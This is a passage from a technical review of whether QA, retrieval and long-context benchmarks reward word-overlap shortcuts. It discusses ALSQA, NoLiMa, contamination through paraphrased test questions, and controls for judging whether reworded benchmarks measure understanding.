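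The two strategies also work together. BM25's nDCG@10 was 0.467 with the original patent queries and random passages, and fell to 0.085 with the 1,500 rewritten queries and the same-field passages.

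## Do current language models still depend on shared words?

Even language models from 2024 could usually answer a question about a short text when the question shared almost no words with the passage containing the answer. With long texts, most of them did much better when the question repeated the passage's words. The best models since then have narrowed this difference, but few published tests include the newest models.

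### Larger readers and misleading overlap

Bandel and colleagues tested whether larger question-answering models rely less on overlap. They built ALSQA, a set of 365 questions on passages from SQuAD 2.0, by having crowdworkers rewrite low-overlap questions to share more words with the passage. The model only has to decide whether the passage answers the question. A model that treats high overlap as a sign that it does will be right on the answerable questions, about half of the set, and wrong on the rest. For example, one passage says that Chrysler stopped making full-sized luxury sedans in 1981. It does not answer the question "What vehicle category did Chrysler change to in 1977?", although it contains most of the question's words.

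Bandel and colleagues measured reliance on overlap as accuracy on the answerable questions minus accuracy on the unanswerable ones. The table gives results for two sizes of ELECTRA after one and six passes through the training data.

| Model | Passes | SQuAD 2.0 | Overlap helps | Overlap misleads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-base | 1 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 53.7 | 37.1 |
| ELECTRA-base | 6 | 83.5 | 90.5 | 54.6 | 35.9 |
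| ELECTRA-large | 1 | 90.3 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 18.1 |
| ELECTRA-large | 6 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 72.3 | 18.8 |

After one pass, the larger model scored 6.8 points higher on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions but 17.7 points higher on questions where word overlap is misleading. Scores on ordinary questions therefore understated the improvement. Part of the gap may come from a general tendency to answer unanswerable questions, regardless of overlap.

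Further training made almost no difference here, but it had a large effect on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Between the first and sixth training pass, BERT-base's gap on HANS fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points. Its accuracy rose from 3.6% to 43.5% where overlap misleads, but fell from 97.3% to 62.0% where overlap helps. The average rose only from 50%, which is the same as guessing, to 53%, so BERT-base had largely stopped using the shortcut without learning a better method. BERT-large did learn something, since its average rose from 59% to 75%.

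A larger model didn't always narrow the gap. On PAWS, an English dataset related to PAWS-X and made up of similarly worded sentence pairs, RoBERTa's gap after six passes was 68.2 for the base model and 70.9 for the large one.

### A fact that shares no words with the question

Newer language models can take in whole books at once. A common test of this ability, called needle in a haystack, hides one sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and asks about it. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the needle by matching those words.

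*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests models without the help of shared words. One of its needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The only word they share is "to", so a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The paper calls this a one-hop question because the model needs one such fact. The two-hop version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony.

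To compare the overlap with that of earlier tests, they used ROUGE-1 precision to calculate the share of the question's words that also occur in the relevant text. This measure is nearly the same as question–context lexical overlap.

| Test | Text compared with the question | Share of question words |
|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench, questions on long documents | Whole document | 0.966 |
| Original needle test | Needle | 0.905 |
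| RULER, questions on several documents | Relevant document | 0.809 |
| BABILong | Needle | 0.553 |
| NoLiMa | Needle | 0.069 |

The ∞Bench figure isn't comparable with the others, because a very long document contains most common words by chance. The difference between the original needle test and NoLiMa is more informative, since both compare the question with a single short fact.

The haystacks consist of short excerpts from ten books. Modarressi and colleagues removed sentences with words close to the question's keywords and anything that could count as another answer. They ran 7,540 tests at each length, combining 58 question-needle pairs, five haystacks and 26 needle positions.

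The table shows the percentage of correct answers by text length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The short-text score uses each question's best result at 250, 500 or 1,000 tokens, so the drop at longer lengths looks slightly larger than it is.

| Model | Short texts | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 91.7 | 87.5 | 84.9 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 |
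| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 94.4 | 79.4 | 68.2 | 57.9 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.8 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 20.6 | 13.7 |

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models in the main experiment scored less than half as high as they had on short texts, although all 13 accept at least 128,000 tokens. GPT-4.1, which Modarressi and colleagues added later, fell to 64.7% at 32,000 tokens.

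Reasoning before answering helped, but on the ten hardest pairs, the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% on texts of 32,000 tokens.

### Putting the shared words back

To check whether these drops only show that long texts are hard, Modarressi and colleagues restored literal matches in two ways and tested Llama 3.3 70B again. In the direct version, the question includes the needle's keyword, such as the Semper Opera House. In the multiple-choice version, the original question comes with four characters' names, one of them from the needle.

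| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Two-hop, multiple choice | 96.3 | 94.6 | 87.2 |
| One-hop | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| One-hop, multiple choice | 98.7 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| Direct | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

Length made no difference with the direct question. The multiple-choice result is more surprising, because answering still requires knowing where the opera house is. Guessing among four names would give only 25%, so it can't explain a score of 87.2%. But the list both restores a matching word and narrows the search to four people, whom the model can check one at a time.

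In a third experiment, Modarressi and colleagues added a sentence that shared a word with the question, such as "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper", well away from the needle. GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its short-text score up to 8,000 tokens without the added sentence, but only up to 1,000 tokens with it. The added sentence drew the model away from the right one even though it doesn't name any character who could be the answer, which makes it a weaker distractor than the ones Jia and Liang used on older models.

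### Why length hurts more without a match

Modarressi and colleagues attribute the drops to attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token influences the next step. The model gives every token j a score sⱼ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If s* is the needle's score, its share is

a* = exp(s*) / [exp(s*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)]

where the sum covers all the other tokens. Suppose the others all score 0 and the needle scores 10 because it repeats the question's words. Its share is 96% in a text of 1,000 tokens and still 41% in one of 32,000. If the needle scores only 7 because nothing matches, its share falls from 52% to 3%. A real model does this many times in parallel, but the example shows why length could matter little with a match and a great deal without one.

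One of their tests supports this account. They kept the needle within the last 2,000 tokens, so its distance from the question stayed the same, and lengthened only the text before it. Llama 3.3 70B still did worse on two-hop questions as the text grew, so distance can't be the whole cause.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured attention directly in five small models. Each model had to find a "needle", a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the question repeated the needle's wording. In the model Liu tested at the greatest lengths, 32,000 tokens of neutral text barely reduced accuracy, but filler sentences in the same format as the needle reduced it to between 11% and 21%. Across the five models, the needle's share of attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance dropped, while text length explained only 2% to 8%.

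Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code, and no reader could know which code was meant, so the result for neutral text is more useful. It agrees with Llama's steady 98.5% on direct questions and suggests that length lowers accuracy only when other text competes with the needle. In NoLiMa, where the needle doesn't resemble the question, ordinary sentences may compete with it enough to lower accuracy. Liu didn't test that case or alter the attention to see whether performance changed with it.

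### Newer models and longer texts

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, October 2026) extended NoLiMa to a million characters, or roughly 240,000 tokens. It used only the needles about a character who is vegan or lactose intolerant. For the vegan, the one-hop question asks who can't eat fish-based meals, and the two-hop question asks who can't eat brandade, a dish made with salt cod.

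The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16 when the model only had to answer. A dash means the text was too long for the model.

| Model | One-hop, 10,000 characters | One-hop, 100,000 | One-hop, 1 million | Two-hop, 10,000 | Two-hop, 100,000 | Two-hop, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
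| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 16 | – | 14 | 13 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 12 | 15 | – | 8 | 4 | – |

On one-hop questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash always found the vegan or lactose-intolerant character in a text about as long as two novels. Each cell has 16 cases, so a difference of two or three answers means little, but GLM-5.2's decline is too large and steady to be chance.

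Banerjee and colleagues also had the models cite the lines that supported their answers, which makes lucky guesses easier to detect. On two-hop questions at a million characters, Gemini 3 Flash gave 15 correct answers and cited the right line for all of them. GPT-5 gave 14 and cited the right line for 13.

GPT-5's score here does not show that it has solved NoLiMa, because the questions about diets must be much easier than the full set. GPT-4o answered 29 of 32 questions correctly (91%) at 500,000 characters in this version, but scored 56.0% in the original on texts of about the same length. GPT-5's score on the full set could therefore be well below its score here.

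Scores for later models are scarce. Banerjee and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 only on a different benchmark. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *NoLiMa 64K*, a public ranking for texts of 64,000 tokens, listed only MiniCPM-SALA, an open model that scored 42.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 69.7% at that length in Modarressi and colleagues' tests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* tests newer models on questions about long documents, where the best score is 88.7%, but it doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

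Small models still struggle on NoLiMa. Zhang, Ping and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026). The models averaged between 11.5% and 28.5% on NoLiMa at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They averaged 66.0% to 99.6% on a RULER task in which the question names the key to look for among many similar ones, even though the texts went up to 64,000 tokens. These figures don't show how the largest models would do.

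The diet questions also show how much retrievers depend on matching words. When Banerjee and colleagues tested retrievers on a million-character text of 5,671 lines, BM25 had to return 307 results to include the needle for every one-hop question, and a dense retriever from OpenAI had to return 104. A reranker, a language model that reads the question together with each candidate line, always put the needle first. So dense retrievers may struggle with these questions because they reduce the question and the line to separate vectors before comparing them.

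### Missing words or missing knowledge?

NoLiMa asks questions that share no words with the needle and that can be linked to it only through a fact about the world. Back-translation normally creates only the first difficulty. It might replace "leap" with "jump", which means nearly the same thing, but linking "Dresden" to "Semper Opera House" requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. A model could therefore do badly on NoLiMa and still handle synonyms well. Modarressi and colleagues didn't include a version with plain synonyms, which would have tested this directly.

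Their results partly separate the difficulties. Models didn't lack the knowledge, since Llama 3.3 70B answered 97.3% of the questions in short texts. One-hop and two-hop questions share equally few words with the needle, yet at 32,000 tokens Llama scored 56.2% on one-hop questions and 25.9% on two-hop questions. The extra step of knowledge must account for most of that difference, so lack of overlap can't be the only reason for low scores.

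Banerjee and colleagues supplied the knowledge by adding a second sentence to the text, such as one stating that brandade is a fish-based dish made with salted cod. With the added sentence, GLM-5.2 answered 79% of the two-hop questions correctly. Without it, and with the same request to cite evidence, the model scored 50% at 10,000 characters and 25% at a million.

Adding this sentence doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge either, because it repeats the word "brandade" from the question. The citations suggest that the repeated word mattered for some models. OpenAI's o3-mini cited the added sentence 88.4% of the time, but cited the sentence about the vegan or lactose-intolerant character, whose wording the question doesn't repeat, only 54.9% of the time. GPT-4o cited the added sentence only 20.9% of the time and the character sentence 71.3% of the time. It may have cited the added sentence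 less often because it could already supply that fact without it.

In another version, the added sentence was false. In one example, falafel contained minced lamb, so the vegan couldn't eat it. Average accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 69.2%, so the models usually found the false statement and reasoned from it, which they couldn't have done from memory alone.

### Would another benchmark reveal the shortcut?

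ALSQA and NoLiMa control overlap deliberately. Researchers more often use an out-of-distribution test, in which they train a model on one benchmark and test it on another. They assume that a model that relies on shortcuts will do badly on unfamiliar data.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using readers trained on SQuAD, five of them popular public models. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured how much each reader's accuracy dropped from the first group to the second. They then ranked the readers from least to most reliant and compared this ranking with their ranking on other benchmarks.

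The table gives Kendall's τ for two shortcuts based on overlap: how many words the question shares with the passage, and how close the question's words are to the answer. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Test used to rank the readers | Shared words | Closeness to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.38 | 0.82 |
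| TriviaQA | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| SearchQA | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| SQuAD's own validation set | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Natural Questions | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Natural Questions was the worst benchmark for detecting reliance on shared words, and among the worst for closeness, even though its questions come from people who had not seen the answer. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that its unusual format, with reference marks in the text, affects models' scores more than shortcuts do. For closeness, testing on SQuAD itself was about as informative as testing on the best outside benchmark.

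Testing a model on other benchmarks can miss a shortcut if the shortcut also works there. When Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large separately on each benchmark, most of the resulting models relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as the one trained on SQuAD. For models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA, the average drop in accuracy without the shortcuts was about five times as large as for the SQuAD model. Yet TriviaQA was among the better benchmarks for detecting reliance on shortcuts, so a benchmark can help detect a shortcut even when models trained on it learn that shortcut. All of these models are small and trained for one task, and nobody has repeated the comparison with large language models.

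## When a reworded benchmark gets harder, does it measure understanding better?

Back-translation lowered every retriever's score on Open-WikiTable, and Kweon and colleagues concluded that retrieval now required more understanding. The reasoning is that systems could answer the original questions by matching words, and rewording removed some of the matches. By this reasoning, the lost points had come from word matching.

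Whether a harder benchmark measures understanding better is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that a benchmark score is evidence of an ability only if the benchmark is an unbiased and representative indicator of it. Lower scores don't make a benchmark unbiased or representative, just as blurring the print on a reading test would lower scores without making it a better test of reading.

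### Four ways to lose points

Rewording the question "Who painted the lantern room green in 1904?" could lower a system's score for at least four reasons:

- The new question shares fewer words with the passage, as in "Which person turned the lamp chamber green in 1904?" This is the intended effect.
- It loses or changes information. "Who painted the lantern room?" has two answers if someone else repainted the room in 1950.
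- It is unnatural. "By whom in 1904 the lantern room green painted became?" is hard to read, even for someone who knows the answer.
- A language model had seen the original question and its answer in training, and doesn't recognise the new version.

Only the first reason supports the claim that the benchmark is now a better test. The second can matter as much as the effect under study, as it may have for the BERT retriever on Open-WikiTable.

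Lin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of unnatural wording. They had a language model rewrite 119 translated Chinese exam questions to sound more natural, while keeping the content and the answer options. Five models scored an average of 2.5 points higher on the rewritten questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.1. Unnatural wording seems to lower scores only slightly, though the interval doesn't rule out a loss as large as many of the losses researchers attribute to overlap.

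The gain was about 10 points on questions that Lin and colleagues classed as especially affected by translation. But they picked these questions because at least one model answered them correctly in English and incorrectly in Chinese. Some of those failures were probably due to chance and would have disappeared on a second attempt without any rewriting.

### Questions the model has seen before

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close variants, were in a model's training data, so the model can answer them from memory. If rewording the questions lowers the model's score, that may be because they no longer match the ones it memorized, not because they share fewer words with the passage.

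A model can also answer reworded questions from memory. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained the open model Llama 2 13B on paraphrases of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4 at the time. Training on Chinese translations of the questions raised it to 80.9%. The usual check for contamination, which looks for long word sequences shared by the training and test data, missed the paraphrases. These gains are larger than accidental exposure would produce, because the model went through the paraphrases 16 times.

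*LogitTrace* (2025) calls this implicit contamination: the effect persists even though the test question no longer looks like the one in the training data.

In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose ten language models that showed no sign of contamination and trained them on the questions of five benchmarks. They then tested the models on versions of those benchmarks changed in 20 ways, including back-translation and synonym replacement.

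Resistance is the share of reworded questions on which a model's result is the same before and after the model is contaminated by training on the benchmark. If that training turns many wrong answers into right ones, resistance is low. None of the 20 rewording methods had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged version on all five benchmarks. Some may have helped on particular benchmarks, but a benchmark builder can't count on back-translation to remove the effect of contamination.

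Contamination can make a model's score on a reworded benchmark misleading. The score may fall because the new wording keeps the model from recalling answers it memorised in training, or stay high because the model can still recall them.

Newer work suggests that reworded copies of test questions are common in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test question in other words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, both programming benchmarks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these copies.

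They also trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on those questions, and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. When the copies made up about 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it from the start. If the result holds for reading benchmarks, even new questions could partly measure a model's familiarity with the benchmark's style.

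### Old and new benchmarks under paraphrase

If contamination causes the drops, they should be larger on older benchmarks, which have had more time to enter training data. Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SPENCE*, using four benchmarks for turning questions into SQL. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and a program ranked them by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original's. Six language models then answered the original questions and the paraphrases.

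Accuracy on Spider (2018) fell even with the closest paraphrases, and by more than 10 to 15 points with the most distant. On SParC and CoSQL (both 2019), the closest paraphrases made little difference or helped slightly, and the distant ones lowered accuracy. Accuracy on BIRD (2023) barely changed. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) likewise reports that sensitivity to rewording correlates with the level of contamination.

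The pattern fits contamination, but the four benchmarks differ in more than age. People who compared 100 of the Spider paraphrases with the originals judged a little over 85% to have the same meaning. If models failed on all the others, that alone could lower scores by about 10 points. The judges found no more errors among distant paraphrases than among close ones, so faulty paraphrases shouldn't make the drop grow with distance. However, 100 examples spread over three distances would reveal only a large difference.

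A loss of word overlap is another possible cause, but Safarzadeh and colleagues didn't measure it. GPT-5 had the table and column names when it wrote the paraphrases, so it may have added some of them to the questions. Still, the close paraphrases mostly replaced words with synonyms or moved a few words. If shared words were the main shortcut on SParC and CoSQL, these paraphrases should have lowered scores more than they did.

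Contamination can't explain any of the drop in BM25's score on Open-WikiTable, because BM25 doesn't learn from questions. Contamination is a more serious possibility for current language models, since most of Open-WikiTable's questions come from WikiSQL, which has been public since 2017.

### Controls that separate the causes

The first control is to compare results on the same questions in both versions, one by one. Sun and colleagues call the agreement fidelity:

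fidelity = 1 − (questions whose result changes / all questions)

Suppose a model answers questions 1, 2 and 3 of a five-question test correctly, and answers 3, 4 and 5 correctly after the questions are reworded. Its accuracy is 60% both times, but only one of the five results stayed the same, so fidelity is only 0.2. The two versions hardly test the same thing, even though the model's accuracy is the same on both.

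Fidelity is a suitable target when the original questions measure ability correctly, as Sun and colleagues assume. But if a model answered some of them through a shortcut, a successful rewording should change those results. Fidelity should therefore be high for careful human readers, but not for a program that counts words.

Comparing results question by question also shows that some drops in score are weak evidence that a reworded benchmark is harder. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o scored 81.8% on 209 original exam questions and 78.9% on the same questions after back-translation. It missed ten questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered four it had previously missed, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.18). A researcher could also read the ten newly missed questions to check whether back-translation had changed their meaning or dropped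 a detail.

The second control is to have people answer the reworded questions with the source in front of them. If human accuracy falls by 3 points and a model's by 10, damaged questions probably account for about 3 of the 10. This is a better check than asking whether two questions mean the same thing, because a small change in meaning doesn't always affect the answer.

One reviewer isn't enough to check reworded questions. When two people reviewed the same 50 of Lin and colleagues' rewritten questions, one accepted 49 and the other 46. The stricter reviewer noticed, for example, a confusion between "half-sister" and "step-sister", which could change the answer to a question about a family.

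*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why an automatic check can't replace people in judging whether paraphrases keep their meaning. The researchers tested models on five paraphrases of each question and found that the number of different answers rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. They took this as a sign that the paraphrases were faithful, but paraphrases with altered meanings would also produce this rise.

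The third control is a paraphrase that keeps overlap constant. "In 1904, who painted the lantern room green?" changes the word order of the original question but keeps the seven words it shares with the passage. If this version lowers a model's score as much as the lamp-chamber version does, lost overlap isn't the cause. If only the lamp-chamber version lowers the score, lost overlap is the likely explanation. The comparison is fair only if both paraphrases are equally natural and differ from the original by a similar amount, which is hard to achieve because keeping the shared words limits what can change.

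Gan and Ng used a similar design on SQuAD, comparing mild paraphrases of questions with paraphrases that included words from near a wrong answer.

### Subtracting one drop from another

The fourth control compares a word-matching system with a neural one. The idea is that a damaged question hurts both, while lost overlap mainly hurts the one that matches words. In this invented example, the scores are top-10 accuracy:

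| | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 70 | 80 |
| Reworded questions | 50 | 72 |
| Drop | 20 | 8 |
| Part due to damaged questions | 3 | 3 |
| Part due to lost overlap | 17 | 5 |

A researcher sees only the first three rows. They would subtract the dense retriever's drop from BM25's and attribute the difference, 20 − 8 = 12 points, to lost overlap. BM25 actually lost 17 points for that reason. The subtraction removes the 3 points due to damaged questions, but also the 5 points that the dense retriever lost because it also relied on shared words. The more the dense retriever relies on them, the smaller the effect appears, falling to zero if both systems rely on them equally.

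Other factors can bias the result in either direction. BM25 ignores word order, so an unnatural sentence may hurt only the dense retriever and shrink the difference further. If rewording drops a rare name, BM25 may lose more than the dense retriever, and the subtraction will then overstate the effect of lost overlap. The result also depends on whether the researcher compares the drops in points or in percentages, as it did for Open-WikiTable.

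Even so, the difference on FormBench's most heavily reworded queries is informative, because damaged questions alone seem unlikely to produce one that large.

### When users repeat the source's words

A benchmark should resemble the task it represents, and some users repeat the words of the text they need, so lexical overlap isn't always a flaw.

*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) compared ways of searching a fictional company's documents, including e-mails, chat messages and support tickets. Each system answered 500 questions, and the paraphrased set covers about 150 of them. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right one scored the percentage of required facts it contained. One system, the file-searching agent, is a language model that looks through folders, searches for exact words and reads what it finds.

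| System | Original, 1,144 documents | Paraphrased, 1,144 documents | Original, 2,254 documents | Paraphrased, 2,254 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 71.4 | 60.1 |
| Dense retriever | 58.1 | 51.8 | 55.7 | 49.9 |
| File-searching agent | 77.4 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 67.2 |

BM25 stayed about 10 to 12 points ahead of the dense retriever after paraphrasing. Wang and colleagues attribute this lead to exact terms in the questions, which help BM25 reject documents that are on the right topic but contain an outdated version, date or decision. The collection includes hundreds of such documents, and a dense retriever easily confuses them with the right one.

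The table doesn't show how much paraphrasing lowered each system's score, because the original scores cover all 500 questions. In separate runs with 1,144 documents, BM25 scored 81 to 82 on a sample of 150 questions in their original wording. If the paraphrased questions come from that sample, BM25 lost 17 or 18 points, not 11. Wang and colleagues also don't report how much overlap the paraphrases removed, so BM25 may have stayed ahead because the paraphrases kept the exact terms. They tested paraphrases only in these two small collections. With all 511,959 documents and the original wording, BM25 scored 50.5 and the dense retriever scored 29.9.

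Repeated words are also hard to avoid in questions about medical research. A question about a certain drug and disease has to name both, and a vaguer version would be a worse question. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about research abstracts, an average of 70.9% of a question's words occur in the abstract.

High overlap doesn't make PubMedQA easy to answer by copying. The benchmark withholds the abstract's conclusion and uses it as the answer. Only 60.0% of the answer's words and 23.2% of its two-word sequences occur in the rest of the abstract. Even a program that was given the answer and copied the sentence that best matched it would reach an F1 of only 34.7.

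People searching for something they haven't read often don't know its vocabulary. A patient may ask about "blood thinners" when the abstract uses "anticoagulants". The people who wrote TyDi QA's questions hadn't seen the answers, and their questions shared far fewer words with the text around the answers than SQuAD's did. PubMedQA and the enterprise benchmark aren't evidence against this, because PubMedQA's questions read like article titles, which people write when they know the article, and the enterprise questions were derived from the documents.

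Both sides can be right, because the appropriate amount of lexical overlap depends on the users. An engineer who types an error code wants the document with that code, so removing it from the test question would make the test less realistic. A benchmark for a patient website should have much less overlap. The overlap in a benchmark should match the overlap in questions from the people who will use the system, which a benchmark builder can only measure by collecting some of their questions.

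### Low overlap is not yet understanding

Even if a benchmark passes all these controls and scores fell because lexical overlap was reduced, a system may need only a list of synonyms to answer the reworded questions correctly.

The program that counted shared words in the passage about the harbour failed on the question "Which person changed the colour of the lamp chamber?" Adding a thesaurus that links "lamp" to "lantern" and "chamber" to "room" lets it find the right sentence again. It then returns the only person in that sentence, Ada Brill, without identifying who did what.

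If the passage instead has "Ada Brill paid Tom Reed to paint the lantern room green", the program finds two people and can't choose between them. A reader has to work out their roles, even if the question repeats every word of the passage. A high-overlap question with a tempting wrong answer tests this ability better than a low-overlap question without one.

Back-translation mostly substitutes synonyms and changes word order, so it can make a benchmark harder for BM25 without testing much beyond knowledge of synonyms. It also doesn't remove the answer-type shortcut, because the answer to a paraphrased "when" question is still a date.

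### Do the rankings change?

Many people use benchmarks only to choose between systems. For them, a shortcut that raises every score equally does little harm.

Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 language models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the original questions and five paraphrases of each, written by GPT-4o mini. Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 scored lower, five stayed about the same and one improved. In 15% to 30% of cases, a model gave at least two different answers to the six versions of a question. Yet Kendall's τ between the model rankings on original and paraphrased questions was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Without ties, a τ of 0.9 means only 5% of model pairs change order.

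This stability is partly due to the choice of models. Their average accuracy ranged from 24%, about the level of guessing, to 87%, and a drop of a few points rarely reverses differences that large. Most of the six benchmarks also test knowledge or common sense without a source passage, so there was little overlap between question and source for paraphrasing to remove.

Rankings are less stable when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, changed the instructions given to 15 models but not the questions. The average τ between rankings was 0.615, which means that about 19% of model pairs changed order. On one measure, where only 0.121 separated the best model from the worst, one model moved ten places. People who use a benchmark to choose among the leading models are usually comparing similar scores too.

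Rewording questions with a language model may also give an advantage to systems built on related models. Rahmani and colleagues found that search systems built on GPT models did relatively well on queries that GPT-4 had written, though there were only 18 such queries. Rewording with models from several developers would reduce this risk.

A stable ranking doesn't show that a benchmark measures understanding. If all the models rely equally on the same shortcut, removing it lowers every score without changing their ranking. The ranking should change when the systems differ in how much they depend on shared words, as it did on FormBench's reworded queries. Lunardi and colleagues compared only language models, so their result can't show whether rewording matters for the choice between BM25 and a dense retriever.
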